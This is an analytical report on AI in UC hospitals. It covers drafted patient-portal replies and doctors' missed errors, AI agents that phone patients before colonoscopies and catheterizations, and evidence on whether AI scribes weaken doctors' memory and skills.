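Drafts may suit nurses better than doctors. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the share of drafts that clinicians used rose from 17.5 percent to 35.8 percent after 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians. In another, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool, and more than 90 percent of the nurses thought it made them more efficient. A UC San Diego doctor found the drafts most useful when covering for colleagues, because replies to patients the doctor didn't know well needed less tailoring.

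Research published in 2026 is broadly consistent with earlier findings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts. It reports that use was low in live pilots, drafts almost always needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

A Dartmouth team analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing an AI reply than writing their own. The drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

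The Dartmouth result is weaker evidence about time than the headlines suggest, because the researchers didn't time doctors in a clinic. According to JUCM, they compared AI drafts with replies by experts and estimated how much editing the drafts would need. The best models cut the expected editing by about a quarter, and the researchers think further gains will depend on adapting the drafts to each clinician's preferences and style. Epic's tool could improve a good deal if it learned how each doctor writes, including how long their replies are and whether they ask about a patient's family.

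### Less tiring, if not faster

Stanford's clinicians reported significantly lower workload and exhaustion after the pilot, even though their reading and writing times hadn't changed. In another pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, 72 percent of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41 percent thought they could reduce time spent on messages. Similarly, in studies of AI scribes, doctors felt less burned out even when they saved hardly any time.

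Starting from a blank page may be the tiring part of replying to patients. Some of the UC San Diego doctors said the drafts gave them a useful starting point, and one liked being able to send a more empathetic reply without taking the time to type it all out. UC San Diego Today's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication* emphasizes this benefit but acknowledges that the drafts didn't reduce response time.

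Surveys like these probably make the tool look somewhat better than it is. At Stanford, 73 of the 162 clinicians in the pilot answered the survey, and those who disliked the drafts may have been less likely to respond. Some UC San Diego doctors strongly disliked the drafts. One said they created more work and always recommended an appointment, which was little use to patients with several illnesses and difficult lives who needed help straight away.

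### What patients think of the replies

Patients generally like AI-written replies, at least in experiments. In a Duke University survey described by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group read replies to three invented messages. They preferred the AI's replies, which doctors had lightly edited, whether the topic was minor or serious. Their satisfaction fell slightly when researchers told them AI was involved, but they still preferred the AI's replies.

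People's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect how caring it seems. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, researchers repeated the Reddit comparison with a large group of online participants, who again rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic. But participants rated answers higher when they thought a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician. This gives hospitals a reason not to disclose their use of AI, though UC San Diego adds a disclosure to AI-assisted replies by default.

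No one in these experiments was waiting for their own biopsy results, and a frightened patient may care less about a warm tone than about whether the answer is right and their own doctor has thought about it. One study in the Irvine review used 50 real messages with a negative tone, and the AI's answers were about three times as long as the clinicians'. The researchers thought the drafts could be useful starting points but could also make an emotional exchange worse.

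Long and elaborate replies also suit some patients better than others. Small and colleagues found that the AI's language was more complex than the staff's and warn that this could cause problems for people who have trouble reading English or understanding medical information. Many patients at UC's hospitals speak other languages, so a satisfaction survey of fluent English readers wouldn't be enough to judge the replies.

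### Would a doctor catch a dangerous draft?

In a simulation published in 2025, researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got a medication's name wrong, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

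The fourth concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within hours or days without treatment. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only 5 of the 20 doctors noticed the problem.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Seven to nine of them (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited, so for each error, at least four doctors edited the draft and still left the mistake in. A hospital that treats editing as proof of careful review would have counted those replies as properly checked.

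In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90 percent of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent said they were safe to use.

The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to spot. After reading several sensible replies, a doctor starts to expect the next one to be sensible. Psychologists call this automation complacency. If the researchers are right, improving the AI won't completely solve the problem. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors who rarely see mistakes may check even less carefully.

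The simulation included only 20 doctors and four errors, so the exact percentages could easily be quite different in another group. The patients were fictional, so the doctors had less reason to be careful than they would at work. More importantly, the study doesn't seem to have had a comparison group answering the same messages without AI. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without AI. The experiment shows that doctors can't be relied on to catch errors in drafts, but not how many extra errors the drafts cause.

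AI drafts also contain serious errors that nobody planted. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, had GPT-4 answer messages from invented cancer patients. Doctors judged 58 percent of the answers acceptable without editing and 7 percent unsafe if left unedited. Those patients had complicated illnesses, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the unsafe share should be lower for routine messages today.

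Limiting the AI to routine messages can be hard because urgent messages may look routine. UC San Diego's pilot covered refills, results, paperwork and general questions, and a parent's question about a vomiting child could easily seem like a general one. A tool like UCLA's could send urgent messages to a nurse before anyone sees a reassuring draft, but at the rate in UCLA's test, it would miss a quarter of them.

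### Does any UC campus let AI reply without review?

No UC campus is publicly known to let AI answer patients' medical questions in the portal without a clinician's review. Longhurst promised that clinicians would review every reply in UC San Diego's pilot. In 2024, Duntugan described draft replies at UCLA as a proof of concept in which a physician would either change the draft or send it unchanged.

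UCLA Health says a chatbot on its website can give patients the name, phone number and schedule of the closest specialist, and that the next version will let them book appointments. The Daily Bruin may have meant this chatbot when it reported that UCLA physicians use AI to "answer patient questions online", since the UCLA Health article it apparently relied on doesn't mention AI replies to portal messages. A mistake in this kind of information, such as a wrong phone number, is much less dangerous than missing a blood clot.

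Under the expansion that UC Health's leaders described in November, AI would talk to patients on the phone without a clinician approving each answer. For written replies, the more immediate problem is doctors approving drafts without really reviewing them. UC San Diego's standard disclosure says that a named doctor "reviewed and edited" the message, which wouldn't be true if the doctor sent the draft unchanged. The logs that Tai-Seale and colleagues used record how long a doctor has a message open before starting a reply and how long the doctor takes to send the reply. UC could use the same logs to find replies sent unedited after a few seconds, and have another clinician check a sample of them.

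## What can an AI agent do on the phone?

An AI agent can call every patient who has a colonoscopy coming up, explain how to prepare, and pass difficult questions to a nurse. Missed appointments and last-minute cancellations fell by roughly half after UC San Diego Health began using one, though other changes may explain some of the drop. There is much less evidence about agents that answer a hospital's general phone line.

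### A call before a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, which has to be empty. Beforehand, patients change what they eat, drink a strong laxative, and sometimes stop or adjust their medicines. If they get this wrong, the hospital may have to send them home. An upper endoscopy, which examines the esophagus, stomach and start of the small intestine, takes less preparation, but the patient still needs an empty stomach.

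Staff often phone patients beforehand, but many can't pick up during the day. At a hospital in Little Rock, many answer only between dinner and their children's bedtime, according to Cheddar's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care human nurses are pushing back*. Calling hundreds of people in that window would take a lot of nurses working overtime, but software can make many calls at once.

UC San Diego's agent started calling patients on December 11, 2025. The hospital hasn't published a full call, but its descriptions, along with descriptions of similar agents elsewhere, give a fairly clear idea of what happens during a call.

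Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner has a colonoscopy on Friday morning. The agent calls her and presumably starts by checking her identity, as other hospitals' agents do. It then gives her instructions based on her information in Epic. UC San Diego Health says the instructions cover preparation steps, medication guidance and logistics, so she might hear when to arrive, when to start the laxative and what to do about the blood thinner. She can ask the agent to explain something. If she asks a question it can't answer, it escalates the call, and a nurse reviews what was said and calls her back if necessary. Staff get a transcript and a record of the call's outcome.

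The medication guidance is probably the riskiest part, since a wrong instruction about a blood thinner could cause bleeding or a clot. UC San Diego built the agent on software from the company Notable. Notable's *Building AI from the inside* (2026) reports that Jeff Pan, who led the team, expected some pushback against letting an agent go through patients' medicines with them. But the hospital's risk leaders supported it, saying it reduced risk when combined with human monitoring and other safeguards. Notable has an interest in telling this story, but the argument is plausible because staff previously tried to call only about a third of patients, and someone who gets no call may also make a mistake with a blood thinner.

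### The parts of an agent

In his August presentation, Singh described an agent as a language model inside a "harness", the software that connects the model to other systems and limits what it can do. His slide covers agents in general, so the examples in this table are illustrations.

| Part | What it does | Example in a colonoscopy call |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets speech and composes answers | Recognizes the brand name of a blood thinner |
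| Memory | Keeps track of relevant facts | Doesn't ask about the blood thinner again |
| Tools | Fetch information or carry out actions | Look up the appointment in Epic |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent may do | Allow it to read the medication list but not change a dose |
| Checks | Test an output before the next step | Compare the arrival time with the one in Epic |

A call can go wrong even if the model works perfectly. If the medication list in Epic is out of date, for example, the agent could give clear and confident instructions about a drug the patient stopped taking last year.

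Singh's slides describe agents as "human on the loop", with the motto "Trust, but verify". Jie Cao, the data scientist who worked on the colonoscopy calls, described them to UC San Diego Health as "human-in-the-loop". Singh's description is more accurate because no nurse approves the agent's answer before the patient hears it. People did make many of the decisions in advance, since clinicians helped turn the preparation guidelines into a structured conversation.

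This kind of supervision works better when the call takes place well before the procedure. If the agent gives a wrong instruction on Monday about a colonoscopy on Friday, a nurse who notices on Tuesday can probably still correct it. If the call is on Thursday evening, a nurse who notices the next morning may be too late.

### More than 500 test calls

Before the launch, UC San Diego staff made more than 500 test calls, according to Singh. The callers included at least six physicians and 20 nurses, and the hospital's patient experience, risk management, and quality and safety teams also ran tests. Some of the calls were "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. A nurse might pretend to be confused about the laxative, or bring up chest pain halfway through. According to Notable, the team also ran automated tests in bulk across different scenarios.

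Five hundred test calls are enough to find common problems but could easily miss rare ones. An error that occurs in one call out of 500 has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 500 ordinary test calls, and it would affect about 12 of the first 6,000 calls to patients. Red teaming improves the odds of finding such errors because testers deliberately look for problems. Singh's slides don't show how many errors the testers found.

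The agent is now calling patients. An AI system analyzes the transcripts in real time, and nurses review every escalated call. This process is weakest when the agent makes a mistake and nobody escalates the call. A patient who hears the wrong fasting time has no reason to complain, and nothing prompts the agent to ask for help if its instructions don't conflict with what it said.

A randomized trial of a different system gives some idea of how often this could happen. Patients at a clinic talked mainly to an audio chatbot, and nurses stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of the research, reports that the software failed to flag 6 of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses. UC San Diego's transcript analysis might catch some such errors. But the studies of AI-written notes found that language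 models are worse at detecting omissions than false statements, so the analysis could miss a call in which the agent never mentioned the blood thinner.

Other hospitals have had nurses check more of the calls, at least at first. WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, kept a nurse on the line for its agent's first 100 calls, according to PSQH's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See*. For the next thousand, a nurse was to review each call within a few hours. Checking a random sample of the calls that weren't escalated would take a hospital much less time than reviewing every call.

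### Fewer missed appointments

Singh compared the agent's results with a baseline from before it started. Here are his percentages as numbers per 1,000 scheduled patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the hospital tried to call | 362 | 1,000 |
| Patients it reached | 246 | 670 |
| Appointments missed or canceled the same day | 100 to 150 | 60 |

For every 1,000 patients, 40 to 90 more kept their appointments or canceled before the appointment day. UC San Diego's target was 50 missed or canceled appointments per 1,000, based on top-performing outpatient surgery centers that make extensive efforts to reach patients.

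The slide's most prominent number is "over 6,000 calls", but many patients got more than one call. A footnote lists about 3,000 calls for 1,600 appointments at La Jolla and Hillcrest, or nearly two calls per appointment. If the 6 percent rate comes from those appointments, patients missed or canceled about 96 of them. At the old rate, they would have missed or canceled 160 to 240. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 1,600 appointments instead of 6,000.

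The share of patients reached rose from 24.6 to 67 percent, but this increase is harder to interpret because the 24.6 percent could be a share of all scheduled patients or only of those whom staff tried to call. The table uses the first reading. On that reading, staff tried to call 362 of every 1,000 scheduled patients and reached 246 of them, or 68 percent, which is almost the same as the agent's success rate. The agent would then be no better than staff at getting people to pick up, and the whole improvement would come from trying to call everyone. On the second reading, staff reached only about 89 of every 1,000 scheduled patients, and the agent's advantage is much bigger.

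Calling again also reaches more patients. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* reports that 49.5 percent of 5,498 AI call attempts connected in a randomized trial of AI-supported care for heart disease. At that rate, two attempts would reach about 75 percent of patients if the second were as likely to connect as the first. So a 67 percent success rate with nearly two calls per appointment is believable but not remarkable.

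### What else could explain the drop?

As with AI scribes, a before-and-after comparison can credit the tool with the effects of other changes, and quite a lot changed at UC San Diego. Shannon Brown, an executive nursing leader, told UC San Diego Health that the team standardized instructions for different procedures and held daily meetings, which led to quick improvements. She said the technology itself revealed gaps in how the hospital communicated with patients. The team also realized that nurses from the outpatient clinics were better suited to talking with patients than nurses from the procedure unit. Clearer instructions and better follow-up calls might have reduced missed appointments even without AI.

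The baseline is also vague, because Singh's slide gives a range of 10 to 15 percent without the dates or locations it covers. If the rate just before the launch was 10 percent, the improvement is less than half as large as it would be if the rate was 15 percent.

Some patients may also have canceled earlier instead of turning up. A patient who learns on Monday what the laxative involves might cancel on Tuesday, which doesn't count as a same-day cancellation. The hospital then has time to offer the slot to someone else, but that patient still hasn't had the colonoscopy.

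Among patients who completed the call, only 4 percent missed their procedure or canceled on the day. People who complete a call probably differ from those who don't, so hearing the full instructions may not explain the low rate. Those who complete it may be more organized, speak better English or have more time, and someone who has already decided to skip the procedure may well hang up.

If every patient the agent reached completed the call, the patients it didn't reach must have missed or canceled about 10 percent of their appointments for the overall rate to be 6 percent. That could mean the call works and patients who don't get it behave as they did before, or that unreliable patients don't answer the phone. The 6 percent figure is better to use because it includes everyone the agent tried to call.

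The same problem affects patients' comments about the calls, because those who hung up are less likely to have sent any in. Singh told the Regents that many patients are thankful for the calls despite generally distrusting AI, the Daily Bruin reported, and his slides quote one who called theirs "the smoothest AI involvement I have ever had with a phone call". In a British focus group of Turkish speakers, one participant said they usually hang up on automated calls in English, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. UC San Diego hasn't published its results by language.

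### Heart patients in New York

The most detailed published results come from Mount Sinai in New York, where an agent called Sofiya phones patients the day before a cardiac catheterization. In this procedure, doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* (Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes 806 calls to 701 patients in early 2025. Sofiya gave instructions about arrival, parking and diet, and asked about allergies and medicines.

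The researchers count 86.4 percent of the calls as successfully completed, including calls that a nurse had to follow up or take over. Here is what happened in all 806.

| Outcome | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse didn't need to call back | 295 | 36.6% |
| Nurse made a quick call to clarify something | 303 | 37.6% |
| Changed to a call with a person | 98 | 12.2% |
| Incomplete because of the patient | 62 | 7.7% |
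| Incomplete because of an AI system error | 48 | 6.0% |

Sofiya still saved time. In a later article in *npj Digital Medicine*, the team estimated that preparing each patient took 8.9 minutes with Sofiya, compared with about 20 when nurses did everything. The yearly saving equaled 37 twelve-hour nursing shifts, or roughly a fifth of a full-time job. The share of calls that needed no callback rose to 42.6 percent in the next 90 days.

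UC San Diego may save less nursing time than its number of calls suggests. At Mount Sinai, 58 percent of completed calls needed some contact with a person. At that rate, UC San Diego's nurses would speak to about 390 of the 670 patients reached per 1,000, slightly more than the 362 whom staff used to try to call. These conversations should be shorter and would go to patients who need them, so they could still be a good use of nurses' time. The estimate of 390 is only a rough guess because the hospitals' agents and procedures differ so much.

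Mount Sinai was also more cautious than UC San Diego. Sofiya wasn't allowed to give advice about medicines, and a nurse reviewed every call before the information entered the medical record. In the first 90 days, the nurses found six calls that failed because of wrong or unsupported answers, including an incorrect callback number. They found none in the next 90 days. If UC San Diego's agent made such mistakes at Mount Sinai's early rate, it would make about 45 in 6,000 calls, and nurses who read only escalated calls might miss some of them.

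UCSF is testing its own prototype agent for heart procedures and narrowly limits what it can discuss. UCSF's *Leveraging AI to Teach Systems-Based Practice* describes plans to try it with some outpatients and review the transcripts for accuracy.

### Colonoscopy patients in New Jersey

Atlantic Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses an AI agent from Artera to call patients a week before a colonoscopy. The agent can speak the patient's preferred language. It confirms the appointment, reminds the patient to pick up their prescription and answers more than 80 questions that clinical leaders have approved. Justice says in *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening* that staff read the conversations to find new questions, such as whether patients can wear their dentures.

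Atlantic Health's agent does less than UC San Diego's. In Healthcare Innovation's *Atlantic Health Implements AI Agents to Enhance Colonoscopy Patient Outreach*, Artera's president, Tom McIntyre, said that it wasn't agentic in the sense of completing an action, such as scheduling the patient. He called this a starting point and hopes to add such abilities later. The agent also draws only on Atlantic Health's own approved material, so that it doesn't give patients information from elsewhere.

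In the first month, 43 percent of patients answered and confirmed their identity, and 39 percent confirmed their appointment. The figures for the share of patients who asked questions seem to conflict. Justice quotes a gastroenterologist who gave 18 percent of the patients contacted, while the press release cited by Healthcare Innovation gives 7 percent. Both could be roughly right if the 18 percent refers only to patients who answered, since 18 percent of 43 percent is just under 8 percent.

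Atlantic Health also says the agent cut the time staff spend managing these calls by 39 percent. The same share of patients confirmed their appointments, so the hospital may have assumed that each confirmation saved a call rather than measuring staff time.

The pilot's design is better than UC San Diego's. About half of the patients got AI calls while the rest got the usual ones, so anything else that changed should have affected both groups. Before the pilot, 20 percent of colonoscopies were canceled. Justice reports that cancellations have fallen, but neither article gives the cancellation rate for either group or explains how the hospital chose which patients got AI calls. The two groups' rates would be better evidence for UC's plan than anything UC San Diego has released.

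### Answering the general line

The plan Rubin described to the Regents includes agents that answer calls and help patients prepare for procedures, but all the results on Singh's slide come from calls the agent made. Such calls are unusually easy for software because the hospital knows who it is calling and why, has the patient's record ready, and can predict most of the questions.

People call hospitals for many reasons, and a routine request can come with an urgent problem. Suppose a man calls to move his colonoscopy to next month and mentions that he has been dizzy and his stools have turned black. These can be signs of internal bleeding. A scheduling agent that only changes the date would do what he asked but could put him in serious danger.

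UC San Diego Health already has an agent that books appointments by phone at any hour, starting in certain departments. It plans to add rescheduling, cancellations and registration for new patients. It hasn't published results for this agent. Those results would be more relevant to a general phone line than the colonoscopy figures are.

Evidence from elsewhere is limited. After a neurology practice put AI on its phones in March 2026, its backlog of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*. But the practice's figures from before the change are mostly rough estimates. The AI also handled only about 64 "communication encounters" a day when the practice was getting 400 to 500 calls. Unless each encounter covers several calls, the AI handled only a small share of the calls.

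Duke Cancer Institute is going further, with an agent on the line that patients call to reach a triage nurse, who decides how urgently they need care. Hughes (2026) reported on December 3, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to nurses by nearly two-thirds and that Duke is extending the agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Patients may still reach a nurse after talking to the agent. The reduction is good news if the other calls were about parking and refills, but even a short delay could matter a great deal for a chemotherapy patient with a fever, who can need treatment within hours.

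### What should count as success?

For the preparation calls, the most useful measure is the share of all scheduled patients who arrive properly prepared and have their colonoscopy. The total would include patients who never answered the phone, canceled early, or arrived with a bowel too full to examine. UC would also need nurses to read a random sample of transcripts to find out how often the agent gives wrong instructions. It would need to track how many minutes nurses spend on reviews and callbacks, too.

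UC San Diego could find out fairly cheaply whether the agent is responsible for the improvement by randomly assigning patients at its East Campus, the next location on Singh's slide, to get a call from the agent or the usual approach. A trial with about 720 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 10 to 6 percent, and the La Jolla and Hillcrest calls already covered more appointments than that. Researchers have randomized patients to AI phone calls before. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025), for example, studied people with an irregular heartbeat after they left the hospital.

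A third group could get calls from staff who try to reach every patient, in the evening if necessary. If those patients did as well as the ones the AI agent called, the benefit would come from making the calls, and UC could choose between software and extra staff to make them.

A general line needs a different test, because whether patients keep their appointments is weak evidence of whether an agent recognizes an emergency. Before letting an agent answer real callers, a hospital could have nurses and actors make several hundred calls in which they mention an urgent symptom in passing, and count how many reach a person within a minute or two. Once the line is open, the hospital could check whether patients who spoke only to the agent went to an emergency room over the next few days.

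## Could AI notes weaken doctors' memory and judgment?

Nobody appears to have tested whether doctors remember less about a visit when an AI scribe writes the note. Some doctors say they remember less, and research on learning makes this plausible. The risk is probably greater for medical students and new doctors, who learn to reason about patients partly by writing notes.

### Roiland's objection

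Roiland told the November meeting that letting AI write chart notes could make physicians worse at remembering their interactions with patients, the Daily Bruin reported. Roiland said that UC sees "the most complicated patients in the world" and that doctors who hurry through visits could miss very rare diagnoses.

This objection combines three claims. The first is that doctors who don't write the note will remember less of the visit. The second is that doctors diagnose partly by writing, so they could miss some diagnoses if they stop. Roiland also expects hospitals to use the time saved to speed up visits. These claims need separate evidence, since a doctor could diagnose a patient correctly and still forget the conversation days later.

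Doctors with scribes have so far seen only slightly more patients. The claims about memory and reasoning are harder to dismiss.

### What the MIT study tested

Roiland cited *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Daily Bruin's summary, the study found that AI users have more trouble recalling information when they let AI write it down. The participants were writing essays, though the summary could be read as describing note-taking.

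The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18. For three sessions, one group wrote with a language model, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

To test recall, the researchers asked participants to quote from their own essays. Those who had used the language model did worst. They also had the weakest "connectivity", a measure of how closely the signals from different electrodes were linked. The researchers call the possible long-term harm of handing over mental work "cognitive debt".

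Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) detailed the problems in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* and calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

The brain recordings are the least reliable part of the study. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on them and didn't explain clearly how they corrected for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance even if the groups didn't differ. The paper also contradicts itself about whether, in the fourth session, the people who gave up the language model quoted more or less accurately than those who switched to it.

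Stanković and colleagues also doubt that quoting a sentence is a good test of learning. Someone can understand an argument without remembering its wording. The MIT researchers asked participants about their arguments too, but didn't report the answers.

One result fits Roiland's worry fairly well. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. Stanković and colleagues count this against the idea of cognitive debt, because the search users also relied on a tool. But the search users still had to compose their own sentences, and that may be why they remembered them. Psychologists call this the generation effect, which Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, summarize as the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. Roiland could have supported the worry better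 by citing that research.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to doctors. A student who gets an essay from ChatGPT may never have thought about what it says, whereas a doctor who uses an AI scribe has still questioned the patient, examined them and decided what to do. The MIT study gives some reason to think that people remember little of a text that AI wrote for them, but it can't show how well doctors remember their patients.

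### What doctors with scribes report

The closest evidence comes from interviews with 17 family doctors around Toronto, which Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. Five described weaker recall of their patients. One said that reading their own typed notes for 15 seconds was enough to recall a visit from the month before, but that the scribe's notes didn't have that effect.

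This doctor suspected that taking notes helps people remember things, but couldn't rule out that the layout of the AI's notes was to blame. The difference matters to a hospital because it could fix a bad layout with a new template.

Five out of 17 isn't a reliable estimate of how common the problem is. The researchers recruited volunteers, and memory wasn't among the standard topics they list for the interviews, so more doctors might have reported the problem if asked. Doctors may also misjudge their own memory, as many at UCSF misjudged the time their scribes saved. When interviewed in late 2024, 12 of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months, and they may have adapted since.

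If AI scribes do weaken doctors' memory, doctors will also be less able to catch the scribes' mistakes, because the main check on a note is the doctor's memory of the visit. One of the Toronto doctors worried about spotting errors between patients and having to remember the corrections until the end of the day.

By contrast, some clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said the AI's notes helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have written down themselves. Both reports could be true, since a doctor might remember less unaided but have a fuller record to consult. For a routine follow-up, the record may matter more. The record helps less when a colleague stops the doctor in the corridor to ask about a patient, or when a new symptom should remind the doctor of something said months ago.

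AI scribes probably involve a trade-off. If they reduce burnout by sparing doctors the effort of holding a whole visit in their heads, as UCSF's researchers suggested, they may also remove effort that helps people remember.

### Writing as a way of thinking

The same Toronto doctor described using a half-written note as a checklist. The doctor knows what to ask a patient with a fever and a runny nose, so a note that looks too short is a warning that some questions were missed. With a scribe, the doctor may not notice until the patient has gone home.

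Scribes can also prompt doctors to think aloud. Some of the doctors Huang and colleagues interviewed explained their reasoning to the patient so that the scribe would record it. This works less well when the doctor suspects something frightening. One doctor told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later recorded that it was large, fixed to the chest and worrying. A draft based on the conversation would have missed the most important part of the doctor's thinking.

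Drafts can also add reasoning. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* recommends that scribes prompt physicians to confirm or refine key conclusions instead of filling them in automatically. A hospital could go a little further and have the scribe record the patient's history but leave the assessment blank. Doctors would save less time, but they would still write the part that takes the most judgment.

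No one knows whether any of this affects diagnoses. Raka and colleagues found no study that measured whether trainees using scribes keep the reasoning skills that writing notes used to build. Rare diagnoses, which Roiland worried about most, would be especially hard to study because a clinic sees few of them.

### The endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose a skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

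| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune.

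That may be right, but it doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomized trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors had only become worse at working without the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had already lost some of their unaided skill. Alternatively, the patients or the working conditions may have changed.

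Working conditions did change between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing. Most of the fall in the detection rate came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists. They had started with a much higher rate than the men, and unusually high rates often drop back without any particular cause.

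The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, which are the more dangerous ones, didn't change.

Even if the software caused the whole drop, a scribe does a different job. The doctors in the Polish study seemed to get worse at looking, which the software partly did for them. By analogy, doctors who use scribes might get worse at writing notes, which would be a nuisance when the scribe is down or a patient refuses it. Concluding that they would get worse at diagnosis requires another assumption. The study is a good reason for UC to measure doctors' unaided skills before and after it introduces a tool, but it doesn't predict what UC would find.

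### Typing is a distraction too

An AI scribe could improve doctors' memory of a visit by freeing them to listen, since people remember little of what they weren't paying attention to. Doctors who write their own notes also forget things. Many type while the patient is talking, and others write the note hours later. Aman Parikh, a professor of emergency medicine at UC Davis, described doctors having to rush to the computer "before they forget important details".

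Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said they could listen more actively with a scribe, keeping eye contact and nodding instead of looking at the screen. One said that mental health patients felt more heard. Two noticed more of their patients' body language, and one of them, for example, could see that a patient was breathing fast without having to ask. Noticing such signs could lead a doctor to a diagnosis they would miss while typing. But scribes can also distract doctors. Some of the products showed a live transcript, and a few doctors interrupted the conversation to correct it.

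*Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters*, a video study of human scribes, found that doctors spent 16.1 percent of the visit looking at the computer when a scribe was present and 29.8 percent when one wasn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients didn't seem to notice. All but one in each group strongly agreed that the doctor had paid attention throughout, though one group had only 19 patients and the other 15. Visits with a scribe weren't significantly shorter, and doctors dealt with about as many problems in them. The researchers evidently weren't studying memory. Data on it would have been useful, because doctors have worked with human scribes for years and Roiland's objection applies to them too.

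### Doctors who are still learning

Experienced doctors may lose a skill if they stop writing notes. Students who never write them may not acquire it at all, which educators call "never-skilling". UCSF's *Medical Student Documentation Policy*, which applies at Roiland's school, describes documentation as an essential skill for physicians. Students learn which facts matter by deciding what to include in a note and in what order.

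Residents, who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty, have the most to gain from scribes. Raka and colleagues point out that residents in the five-center study spent 94 fewer minutes in the medical record per eight scheduled hours, a saving about seven times the average for all adopters. In a Yale pilot with 47 trainees, average scores for mental workload fell from 56.3 to 43.3 out of 100. These are large benefits for people who work very long hours, but residents who save more time may also be missing more practice.

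UC Davis opened its AI scribe, Abridge, to all fully trained physicians in October 2025, when 370 had already used it, according to UC Davis Health's *AI scribe tool now available to all attending physicians* (2025). It then began a pilot for emergency medicine residents, the first residents at UC Davis to train with an AI scribe. UC Davis Health's *Pilot program in emergency medicine department trains residents to use AI tool* (2026) says the residents learn to use it with patients, review its notes and understand its risks. Parikh, who oversees the pilot, argues that residents need to train with the tools they will use in practice.

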